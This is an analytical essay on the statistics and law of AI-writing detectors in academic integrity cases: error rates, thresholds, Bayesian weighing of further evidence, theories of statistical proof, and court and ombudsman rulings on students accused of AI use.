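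A stricter threshold also does little to protect students who used AI with permission. Huang and colleagues found that their detectors classed 17% to 42% of human-written, AI-polished peer reviews as AI, even at a threshold that flagged only 0.005% of human passages. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 barely changed the share of AI-polished abstracts it flagged, but increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.8%.

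Huang and colleagues had more success when they treated polished texts as a separate class. They trained new detectors to recognise polished texts and set a second threshold so that at most 0.1% of a large collection of polished passages counted as AI-generated. The new detectors classed at most 3% of polished peer reviews from another source as AI-generated, but they caught only 77% to 84% of the AI-generated passages in the researchers' own tests. A university that allows polishing should likewise include polished essays among its control texts.

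### Choosing which error rate to fix first

A tester can set the false positive rate and accept the resulting detection rate, or do the reverse. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, the August 2026 study of exercises designed to expose copied chatbot answers, required a detection rate of at least 95% and then chose the threshold with the lowest false positive rate.

Its exercise has 20 multiple-choice questions with images. The researchers chose a wrong answer to each question at random and altered the image slightly, so that AI assistants would tend to give that answer while people would still see the same question. A student who copies from an assistant repeats many of these wrong answers, which few honest students would happen to choose. The test combines the evidence from each question in a likelihood ratio.

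The resulting limit on the false positive rate, 7.21 in 10,000, is the sum of separate limits for the three assistants that the exercise was built for, on the same principle as Bonferroni's correction. It therefore accounts for comparing one student with all three assistants, but a university with 100,000 students should still expect up to about 70 false flags.

| How genuine students answer | False positive rate, at most | Probability of copying at a 1% base rate | Probability of copying at a 5% base rate |
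|---|---|---|---|
| Educators' estimates | 0.07% | at least 93.0% | at least 98.6% |
| Cautious assumption | 2% | at least 31.7% | at least 70.8% |

Under the educators' estimates, a flag is strong enough for Blackstone's ratio at base rates of both 1% and 5%. Under the cautious assumption that a genuine student picks the chosen wrong answer half the time, a flag falls short of the required 90.9% at both base rates. How genuine students answer therefore matters more here than which of the two base rates is used.

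Fixing the detection rate first can be dangerous. When the researchers applied the exercise to GPT-5.4, an assistant it was not built for, they had to flag about 26% of honest students to keep the detection rate at 95%. At a base rate of 1%, 3.5% of those flags would be correct. If they had fixed the false positive rate instead, the test would have missed most of the copying from GPT-5.4 but would not have flagged so many honest students.

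### When a conformal guarantee holds

Conformal p-values can guarantee a false positive rate without assumptions about how the detector works or whether its scores follow a bell curve. But they require the control texts and the new human essay to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. Roughly, the new essay must not differ from the control texts in any systematic way that affects the detector's scores.

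When this is true, the method works well. Janga and Zhan set a target false positive rate of 5% for three open detectors at six text lengths and repeated the test with 300 random splits of their documents. The average rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% in every case. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) calibrated open detectors on human texts in Kazakh to a false positive rate of 1%, and the detectors flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human texts. They also missed much of the machine-written text, because the guarantee does not limit how much they miss.

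A detector's false positive rate may not hold for texts of a different length from those used to set its threshold. When Janga and Zhan set Binoculars' threshold to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, the same threshold flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens. They therefore calibrated each length separately, and proposed that a detector give no verdict at lengths where it catches too little AI text to be useful.

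False positive rates also vary by genre. Even with the right text length, a threshold that gave one detector a 5% false positive rate on a mixture of human texts flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. The guarantee held for the mixture, but it would not protect someone who writes like an encyclopedia. Zhu and colleagues also found higher false positive rates when their control texts came from a single source, such as BBC News. A university would do best to set its threshold using old essays from the same course and type of assignment, and must not use essays on which the detector was trained.

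The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of control texts, so the true rate for any one set may be higher or lower. In simulations with a target of 1%, Janga and Zhan found that 100 control texts usually gave a true rate between 0.02% and 3.7%. With 1,000 texts, the range narrowed to 0.5% to 1.8%. A university with only a few hundred old essays should therefore set its target well below the rate it is willing to accept.

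The guarantee also does not hold for each writer separately. By Garland's argument, a threshold that protected every student could leave the detector catching almost nobody.

### Screening and punishment

A university can set a lower threshold for looking into an essay than for punishing its author, because a mistaken punishment does more harm. C is small if a false flag only leads a teacher to reread the essay or ask about a draft, but it should be far above 1 if the flag leads to a failed degree.

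Suppose 1% of the 100,000 students are guilty and an unnecessary conversation is half as bad as a missed offence (C = 0.5). The university should then look into a case when the probability of guilt is above 33%. If the detector catches 90% of guilty students, α can be as high as 1.8%. At that level, the university will speak to about 900 guilty students and 1,800 innocent ones, which may be a reasonable use of its time if the conversations are harmless.

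Accusing one of those students requires much more evidence. By Blackstone's ratio, the odds of guilt must rise from 1:2 to 10:1, so the other evidence must be 20 times as probable if the student is guilty as if the student is innocent. Running the same detector again would not provide that evidence.

Other fields make the same distinction. FIDE, for example, sets a much lower threshold for a z-score when it only supports other evidence. In particle physics, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to shortlist regions worth examining, and does not treat being shortlisted as the main evidence for a discovery.

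The loosest GPTZero settings in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could be suitable for choosing which essays to read again, but a university that used them to punish applicants would be treating a reason to ask questions as proof of AI use.

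## Adding other evidence, and whether statistics alone can be enough

When a flag leaves a student's guilt in doubt, a panel can look at drafts, references and earlier work, or question the student. Bayes' rule treats each new item like the flag, by multiplying the odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio. But items of evidence often overlap, so the panel has to work out each ratio given the evidence it has already counted. For two items, E₁ and E₂, the combined ratio is

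P(E₁ | guilty) / P(E₁ | innocent) × P(E₂ | guilty, E₁) / P(E₂ | innocent, E₁).

The vertical bar means "given". If E₁ is a flag, the second fraction includes only flagged students and compares the guilty ones with the innocent ones.

### When a second detector agrees

Suppose a detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 flags an essay in a course where 1% of students cheat. The student is then 47.6% likely to be guilty. The teacher tries a second detector, which catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, so its likelihood ratio on its own is 95. If it also flags the essay, multiplying the odds of guilt by 95 would raise the probability to 98.9%.

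Now suppose both detectors react to the same formulaic style, so the new one flags 80% of the human texts that the old one wrongly flagged. If it also flags 95% of the AI texts that the old one caught, a second flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the probability of guilt to 51.9%.

The teacher would learn more if the two detectors disagreed than if they agreed. Among students the old detector flagged, the new one clears 5% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, so being cleared divides the odds of guilt by four and lowers the probability to 18.5%.

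*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement between detectors to agreement between phrenologists, because the detectors share the same flaws. The overlap varies from one pair of detectors to another, and a tester can measure it, as Visokay and colleagues did on old web pages. If two detectors' errors are independent, the second detector's agreement counts for its full likelihood ratio.

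### Drafts, references, earlier work and interviews

Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* lists the kinds of evidence that the university's hearing board considers in AI cases, and states that no single item should be used alone. The table adds some of this evidence to the two flags. Most of the percentages are invented to show the method, because nobody has measured them. Each percentage is a share of the students for whom everything in the rows above is also true.

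| Evidence | If guilty | If innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | | 1% |
| First detector flags the essay | 90% | 1% | 90 | 47.6% |
| Second detector agrees | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 51.9% |
| No draft history | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 61.8% |
| Student cannot explain the argument | 60% | 10% | 6 | 90.7% |
| Essay cites an invented source | 20% | 1% | 20 | 99.5% |

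The missing drafts add little because half of the honest students have none either. Even if every guilty student lacked a draft history, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. It could reach 20 if the course required students to keep their drafts and only 5% of honest students failed to. Bassett and colleagues argue that a university must put such a requirement in writing before students start work, and that it is otherwise unfair to penalise students who have no drafts.

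A complete version history helps the student, but less than it used to. Bassett and colleagues point out that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, much as a person would. If half of honest students and 5% of guilty ones can produce a convincing history, producing one divides the odds of guilt by ten. If 25% of guilty students can, it only halves the odds. A history in which most of the text appears in one session is ambiguous, since the student may have pasted it from another file.

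An invented source is much stronger evidence, because few people make up a title, an author and a publication record themselves. *AI Detection Tools and Academic Punishment* describes a 2024 lawsuit over a Massachusetts school's penalties in which such sources made the student's AI use fairly easy to prove. But if a student asked a chatbot for references and then wrote every sentence unaided, the invented source would show only that the student used AI, not that AI wrote the essay. The percentages in the table therefore have to be for the specific allegation. Bassett and colleagues suggest the simpler option of charging the student with submitting fabricated references, which is misconduct regardless of how the references were produced.

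Comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing relies on an assumption from forensic linguistics that people have fairly stable and distinctive language habits. Mikros cites the Unabomber case, in which twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writings. A panel in an AI case is usually looking for a mismatch, which has many more innocent explanations than a match does. Bassett and colleagues mention feedback, familiarity with the subject, illness and experiments with style as explanations, and warn that suspicious staff will notice differences and overlook similarities.

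Earlier writing is more useful for testing whether the student's normal style sets off the detector. Suppose the university has five essays that the student wrote under supervision, and the detector flags two. The false positive rate for this student is then roughly 40%, not 1%, and the flag on the disputed essay has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the detector flags none of the five, a rate as high as 40% is unlikely, because a student with that rate would have only an 8% chance of passing all five times. The test requires the earlier essays to be the student's own work, and Mikros notes that this is increasingly difficult to assume of any document.

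An interview tests whether the student understands the essay, but honest students can also do badly because they are nervous or wrote the essay months ago. If students with limited English are more likely both to be falsely flagged and to struggle in an interview, perhaps 30% of flagged innocent students will fail, rather than 10%. The ratio then falls from 6 to 2.

Bassett and colleagues seem undecided about interviews. They say that a student under investigation has a right to stay silent and that doing so must not count against them, but also that refusing to respond, or being unable to discuss the work, is strong evidence. How strongly silence suggests guilt depends on how many innocent students stay silent. If a university promises not to hold silence against anyone, more innocent students will probably choose it, which makes it weaker evidence.

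A confession can be strong evidence, although Bassett and colleagues are right that it does not show the detector to be reliable. The confession's likelihood ratio depends on how many innocent students would confess. If 40% of guilty students and 1% of innocent ones confess freely, the ratio is 40. If the university offers a lighter penalty for confessing, and the shares rise to 60% and 20%, the ratio falls to 3. The panel also has to check what the student admitted. In the ombudsman's case described earlier, the university treated a remark about finding synonyms with Google as an admission of AI use.

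Bassett and colleagues also criticise staff who search a flagged essay for supposed signs of AI, such as "delve" or "in conclusion". A long enough list will match almost any essay. If a list has 30 signs that each appear independently in 10% of honest essays, 96% of honest essays will contain at least one sign and 59% will contain at least three. The detector may also have flagged the essay because of the same prose style, in which case the panel would be counting the same evidence twice.

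They also claim that no combination of detector results, style markers, changes in style, missing drafts, silence and pressured confessions can ever make misconduct more likely than not. This is too strong. In their own example, a flag from a detector with the same error rates as ours makes misconduct 90.9% likely at a base rate of 10%. They reply that nobody can know the base rate, but a panel doesn't need to know it exactly. With a likelihood ratio of 90, any base rate above about 1.1% makes misconduct more likely than not, and a university can often show that its base rate is above that level by correcting its flag rate for false positives.

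They have more serious doubts about the ratio itself. Today's students may have picked up habits from the AI text they read, so the false positive rate for their unaided writing could be higher than in tests on older essays.

### Gatecrashers, buses and prisoners

Even if the numbers are right, many people would hesitate to punish someone because of a probability. Philosophers and lawyers have studied this reluctance through three imaginary cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

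- **The gatecrashers** (Cohen, 1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator.
- **The Blue Bus** (Tribe, 1971). A bus hits a colour-blind woman, and there are no other witnesses. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. She sues it.
- **The prisoners** (Nesson, 1979). Ninety-nine of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and the other takes no part. Prosecutors charge one of the 100, with no evidence of what he did.

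The gatecrasher case gives the following argument:

1. A civil court should find against a defendant if the evidence makes liability more probable than not.
2. The evidence makes it 50.1% probable that this spectator did not pay.
3. The court should therefore find against him.

Most people reject the conclusion, so they have to reject one of the premises. The same reasoning would let the organisers win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because convicting any one of the prisoners still seems wrong even though each is 99% likely to be guilty.

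The bus case resembles a real one. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and did not stop. She sued the only company with a bus line on that street and lost. The state's highest court said in 1945 that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her, but that this was not enough.

Courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable than statistics. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare a company that owns 70% of the buses with an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time. The risk of error is the same, but a court would normally find against the company on the eyewitness's word and not on its share of the buses. They see the same pattern outside the law. Someone whose lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't *know* that it has lost until they check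 the result in a newspaper, even if the newspaper is as likely to be wrong as the ticket was to win.

### Why a high probability might not be enough

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it has no causal link to what the defendant did. In her version, six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. If a witness said that the taxi looked red, its colour would explain the testimony. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident. Thomson argues that without a causal link, a correct belief about the defendant is just luck, like a correct prediction that a friend will lose a lottery.

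However, a court often cannot tell whether the causal link exists. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, imagines a witness who lies to damage the bus company. The bus did not cause that testimony, but a court with no reason to doubt the witness may properly rely on it. Thomson herself says it is very hard to explain why a causal link should matter when it need not make guilt more probable.

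Enoch and colleagues propose that a verdict should be **sensitive** to the truth, meaning that the court would probably not have reached it if the facts had been different. If the bus had belonged to another company, a decent eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned just as many buses. They think sensitivity matters because of incentives. If a court will convict a spectator because most of the crowd did not pay, buying a ticket won't protect him, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If we were choosing a legal system for our children, they argue, we should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its verdicts rest on less respectable grounds.

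Smith objects that a bad case can rest on sensitive evidence and a good one can lack it. Suppose that 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one of them paid. Joe is among them, and there is no other evidence. If Joe is a looter who would otherwise have gone home with nothing, the evidence is sensitive, because he would not have been carrying a television without the theft, yet it still seems wrong to convict him. If Joe is the customer who paid, the same evidence is insensitive, so a court would have to know whether he was guilty before it could apply the test. Enoch and colleagues answer that bad testimony may well be insensitive, but that even good statistical evidence is insensitive, which is the claim the Joe case challenges.

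Smith proposes that evidence supports a verdict only if an error would need an explanation. If an eyewitness names the wrong company, something must have gone wrong, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the verdict rests on market share and the bus belonged to the company with 20% of the market, the error needs no explanation. He would add this requirement to the usual probability threshold, because testimony can meet the requirement and still be quite likely to be wrong.

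Smith's standard would rule out a conviction when a DNA database search finds a suspect and there is no other evidence, because the match could be a coincidence with no further explanation. He accepts that some people will see this as a reason to reject the standard. Enoch and colleagues ask why a court should care whether an error has an explanation, since an innocent person suffers just as much either way.

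The remaining answer is to accept that a high enough probability is sufficient. Defenders of this view point out that eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and that a court which ignores good statistics will make more mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend the view outright. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) argue more moderately that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradictions but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good fact-finding. The main objection to the full view is that 499 paying customers at the rodeo could lose in court, and having paid would not protect them.

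Some defenders of probability avoid that result by rejecting the second premise. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Kaye that the lack of any evidence beyond a statistic is suspicious and should itself lower the probability. Nance argues similarly that a defendant should not lose if expected evidence is missing. This reasoning does not help with the prisoners, where there is nothing more to find. It fits universities well, because the student is available for an interview and earlier essays are usually on file. A university that presents only a score has left out evidence it could easily have collected.

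### Which kind of evidence is a detector score?

A base rate alone is the same kind of evidence as in the gatecrasher case. A panel that punished an applicant because 56% of that year's applicants were flagged would be treating the applicant like a spectator at the rodeo. A flag is stronger evidence because the detector examined this applicant's essay. An honest student has perhaps a 1% chance of being flagged, whereas the innocent prisoner was certain to be in the yard.

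But students flagged in a mass scan are in a position like that of the prisoners. A university that punishes all of them on the flag alone knows in advance that some are innocent, about one in eleven in the earlier example with a 10% base rate.

A detector's score only partly satisfies Thomson's test. If an AI wrote the essay, its choice of words caused the score, which is the kind of link she wants. But the report would look the same if the words, and so the score, came from an honest student who happens to write that way.

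A flag is sensitive for most students, because the detector would probably have passed the essay if they had written it themselves. But a student whose normal style resembles AI writing would have been flagged anyway, so the flag is not sensitive for them, and obeying the rule against AI use gives them little protection. Running the detector on work written under supervision can help a panel find out which kind of student it is dealing with.

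By Smith's standard, a flag alone would probably not be enough. A detector flags some honest essays even when it is working normally, so a false flag needs no special explanation. But if an innocent student's essay contains an invented source, there must be some explanation of how it got there.

Someone who thinks a high probability is enough would accept a flag from a good detector, provided the base rate and error rates apply to the student. They may not apply, because a student's own false positive rate may be far from the average. Under all of these approaches, the panel therefore has a reason to look for evidence that can distinguish AI text from the work of an honest writer with a similar style.

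### What the university has to prove, and how firmly

Most universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which Washington State University describes as 51%. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, which has no agreed probability. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Thomson cites a survey in which almost a third of judges put that at a probability of 1, and more than two-thirds at 0.95 or less. The table shows how strong the combined evidence must be for each standard, using 75% and 95% as rough figures for the two higher ones.

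| Standard | Probability of guilt | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | over 50% | over 99 | over 9 |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 297 | 27 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 1,881 | 171 |

A flag with a ratio of 90 just fails to meet the lowest standard at a base rate of 1%. At 10%, it meets the two lower standards but not the criminal one. The evidence in the earlier table, up to and including the failed interview, gives a probability of 90.7%, just below what Blackstone's ratio requires.

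*The Philosophy of Legal Proof* argues that nearly every account of proof has cut-offs, because a small difference in the evidence can also decide whether a doubt is reasonable. It may seem arbitrary that 51% is enough and 49% is not, but putting a number on the standard only makes the cut-off visible.

The standard of proof is how sure the panel must be, and the burden of proof falls on the side that loses if the panel isn't that sure. That side is normally the university, but Bassett and colleagues found an exception at Brewton-Parker Christian University, whose policy makes students responsible for proving that their work is original. In a scan of 100,000 essays with a base rate of 1%, our detector flags 990 innocent students. If half of them kept no drafts, such a rule would leave 495 without the most obvious way to clear themselves. Bassett and colleagues add that the burden can shift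 to students in practice even where the policy places it on the university, because students feel forced to respond to a score they cannot check.

The university also has to prove every part of the allegation, which creates what lawyers call the conjunction problem. Suppose a panel is 70% sure that an AI wrote the disputed passage and, independently, 70% sure that the rules prohibited it. Each part meets the balance of probabilities standard, but the probability that both are true is only 49%.

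The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cheng's solution, which is to compare the university's account with each rival account separately. Here the rivals have probabilities of 21%, 21% and 9%, so the university would win. Urbaniak objects that this splits up the defence. The student broke no rule under any of the three rival accounts, and their probabilities add up to 51%. The objection seems right for a misconduct panel, which should ask whether the whole allegation is more likely than not.

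Minding the Campus' *Can Collective Proof Help Detect AI Cheating?* (2025) suggests that colleges could choose their statistical tests in advance, give students a set way to challenge the results, and have them sign a statement on admission accepting statistical proof. Fixing the tests in advance would stop staff from trying detectors until one flags a student's work. The signature would help much less, since it would not reduce the number of honest students flagged, and few applicants could refuse to sign.

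## Schools, universities and the courts that review them

Washington State University already barred instructors from using an AI detector as the only evidence against a student. In February 2026, it cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector in the middle of a semester. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) gave instructors two figures to support the decision, both of which are easy to misread.

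### 1,485 false flags and 33% of hearings

Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of student work at the university in the autumn of 2024. Davis multiplied that number by a false positive rate of 1% and concluded that Turnitin had probably flagged almost 1,485 human-written pieces as AI-generated.

Like Vanderbilt's 750, this figure is a projection from an assumed error rate, not a count of essays found to be wrongly flagged. It also does not show how many students faced an accusation, since instructors could ignore a flag.

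Davis did not report how many flags Turnitin returned. That number would have put an upper limit on the share of flags that were false.

The other figure, from the university's hearing boards, is that 33% of their AI cases from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector result. The boards were applying a rule that a score alone is never enough, so they would have cleared a guilty student on the same evidence. The 33% is therefore not the share of accused students who were innocent. If these were typical flags from the detector in the earlier examples, about 91% of the cleared students would be guilty at a base rate of 10%, and about 48% at a base rate of 1%.

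The 33% does show that instructors kept accusing students on the basis of a score alone, even though the rule meant that these accusations had to fail. The accused students still had to go through a hearing. Davis reports growing distress and anger among students over accusations that began with false positives.

The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records instructors' objections to the cancellation. They had no warning of it, and they asked how the university had collected its data on student distress and whether the data were representative. Some had used a detection score only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing, and they complained that Davis's argument for it rested largely on a misuse that the rules already prohibited. Instructors also asked who would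 help them in online and writing-heavy courses while the university was buying more AI products and encouraging students to use them.

In its reply, the Senate accepted that instructors should have had more notice and said the timing was due to when the subscription came up for renewal. Davis told the Senate that most comparable universities avoid detectors because of false positives and the complaints that follow.

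The objection about misuse is strong. The university could have stopped the hopeless cases by requiring other evidence before an instructor could refer a student. Davis also warned instructors not to rely on their own suspicions, because research has found that even experts wrongly identify at least 4% of human texts as AI-written, which he notes is higher than Turnitin's rate. If instructors who lose access to the detector rely on their impressions instead, they could falsely accuse more students.

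### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, belonged to its support programme for autistic students. In November 2024 he submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the programme. His professor gave it a zero and three days later reported him for using generative AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to the professor, Newby denied that AI had produced the essay but said he had used Grammarly.

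Newby objected in writing the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Two weeks later the university's academic integrity officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim a second time.

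Newby appealed. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient. The penalty was light, but a second offence could have meant expulsion, so his parents hired a lawyer, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

In January 2026 a trial court judge in Nassau County annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation so badly that the finding had no rational basis. Adelphi had also broken its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser of his choice, ignoring the results from the two other detectors, and sending his appeal to the person who issued the original decision.

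When a private university disciplines a student, a New York court considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also considered the essay's content. Judge Marber did not examine the claim about Turnitin, and did not rule on whether AI detectors are reliable or whether Newby had used AI. CBS News nevertheless reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI.

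The law firm Steptoe's *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026) uses the Adelphi case to warn universities against relying too heavily on detectors. The advice is good, but Adelphi could have lost in the same way with a much better detector.

Marber required Adelphi to consider the parents' results but did not say how much weight to give them. Parents and teachers can both keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want, so a panel would need to know whether the family had tried any others. It would also need to know how often those two detectors clear essays that an AI wrote.

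### Cases that universities won

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost in two courts. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. The four graders became suspicious and put the exam questions to ChatGPT. Its answers contained examples nearly identical to Yang's and some wording that matched his exactly, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Yang's answers also contained ideas from outside the course and didn't read like his earlier work.

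A panel of five faculty members and students unanimously found against Yang after a full hearing. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that Yang objected to an AI-probability score among the evidence. According to the report, the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, rather than relying on detectors. The university expelled Yang, who then lost his legal right to stay in the United States.

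A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in October 2025, saying that judges should interfere with academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding.

The statistical problem remained even though no detector was used. Graders who say they can recognise AI writing also have a false positive rate, and the courts deferred to their judgement without needing to know that rate. The strength of the ChatGPT comparison depends on how many answers the graders generated before they found the matches, and on how often honest candidates' answers would match ChatGPT's. Comparing the other candidates' answers with the same ChatGPT output would have been a simple test. *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use*, published in The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter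 that favours detection, calls comparisons with ChatGPT output far from convincing in general, but describes the similarities in this case as more compelling than expected.

German courts have accepted similar reasoning. In a case before Munich's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht München, 2023), a university had rejected an applicant to a master's programme after software classed 45% of his essay as very probably AI-written. The university called this only an indication and said that two experienced examiners had then judged the essay's sentences and composition too perfect for someone with a bachelor's degree.

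The university won, and the software played only a minor part, according to DFN's *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024), a set of lecture slides on the case. The court accepted prima facie proof, under which the university had to show a pattern typical of cheating and the applicant then had to show why his case might be an exception. Marked differences from other applicants' essays can establish the pattern. This is hard on an honest applicant who writes unusually well, because his essay also differs from the others. The examiners also knew that the essay they were checking was suspect, just as the listeners in the English-test scandal knew that the recordings they reviewed had been flagged.

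More recent German rulings mostly concern what counts as cheating. In February 2026 the administrative court in Kassel upheld a decision barring two students from retaking exams and classed their unauthorised AI use as serious deception, according to guidance from Hochschule Stralsund (2026). In December 2025 a Hamburg court refused a ninth-grader's urgent application against a failing mark for a reading diary. The court held that using AI could be cheating even where no school rule named the tools, according to *ChatGPT in der Schule*.

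A case that is still open could test a detector more directly. A student on Yale's executive MBA programme sued after the university suspended him over a final exam. He alleges that GPTZero flagged the exam and that he was pressured to confess, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*. The judge refused him an injunction, and in November 2025 she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025).

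### Complaints to the ombudsman

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, can look more closely than most courts at how a university weighed its evidence. In a case it published in July 2025, a student received a zero after a detector flagged an essay. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had agreed that the student had not used AI for that one. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, even though it was satisfied that the panel had looked at the essay itself and not only at the score. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) reports that the student was autistic and that the university cleared them when it reconsidered. The earlier false flag matters because it suggests that the detector's false positive rate for this student is well above average.

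In another case, a university questioned an international student so long after submission that the student had trouble remembering the work. The student had used Grammarly, believing the rules allowed second-language writers to do so. The OIA upheld that complaint too. But according to its summary, it sided with the university in a different case, where a student had admitted in an interview to writing a dissertation with AI help and had not declared it.

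An MBA student ran a marker's feedback through a detector and complained when it classed part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university replied that its markers used a set template, and the OIA rejected the complaint. A template is a reasonable explanation for formulaic prose, and students who learn to write essays to a fixed structure can offer much the same explanation.

### Who still uses detectors

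Turnitin advises on its website against treating its score as the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Many universities have the same rule. The University at Buffalo, for example, told the magazine that instructors must have additional evidence. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) asked nine South African universities about their policies. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many stressed that a result could not be conclusive.

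Other institutions give detector scores more weight. Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that some universities have set explicit thresholds above which disciplinary action may follow. Scroll.in reports that major Chinese universities adopted detectors unusually quickly, although Nanjing University has issued a notice acknowledging their limits.

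Louisiana State University still uses Turnitin, though it acknowledges that the detector flags some human writing and misses some AI writing. The university received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds in the autumn of 2025, and 693 were still open in mid-January, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026). One student still waiting was a freshman whose essay about a personal experience had received an AI score of 100%. Without credit for the course, she counted as a part-time student and risked losing two scholarships before the university decided her case.

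A university's official policy may not control what its staff do. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detectors and has disabled Turnitin's. The MBA student's complaint, however, concerns a different detector at Yale's business school.

Many universities have also dropped Turnitin for reasons unrelated to false accusations. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes a dispute over new contract terms that would let the company process students' work with AI tools. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania had announced that it would keep the detector after a successful pilot. It then let the contract lapse on legal advice, because the new terms gave Turnitin a permanent licence to develop products, including AI products, from student papers (Arcadia University, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection*,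 2026). Turnitin replies that it uses student work to train a classifier that recognises AI text, not a generative model. The table's information on the Australian university comes from a radio station's summary (Y94, 2025), and its information on Waterloo comes from Aformeziem.

| University | End of use | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Catholic University | March 2025 | The detector was ineffective |
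| Waterloo | September 2025 | Unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusation |
| Washington State | February 2026 | False positives and student distress |
| Westminster | July 2027 | Little use against AI cheating, confusion from running several systems, risk of false positives |
| Arcadia | June 2026 | Use of student papers to develop AI |
| Southampton | When its current contract ends | Use of students' work for AI |
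| Newcastle | End of the 2026–27 academic year | Possible use of staff and student data for AI |

Only the first four of the seven universities based their decisions even partly on how well detection works, so counting all seven as having rejected detectors for their errors would nearly double the true number.

### The case for keeping them

Instructors who want detectors usually defend them as a way to choose which essays to examine more closely. An instructor with 150 essays to mark cannot compare each one with the student's earlier work. Before the dispute over its contract, Arcadia University also argued that a detector built into its own system reduced the number of student papers that staff uploaded to unvetted websites. An instructor without an official detector may paste essays into a free one with a much higher error rate.

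Undetected cheating also harms honest students. Honestly earned grades lose value if employers and graduate schools cannot tell them from grades obtained with AI, and a student who spends two weeks on an essay may lose a prize or a scholarship to someone who generated one in two minutes. Goldbach (2026) reports in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE found that AI can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement from the student.

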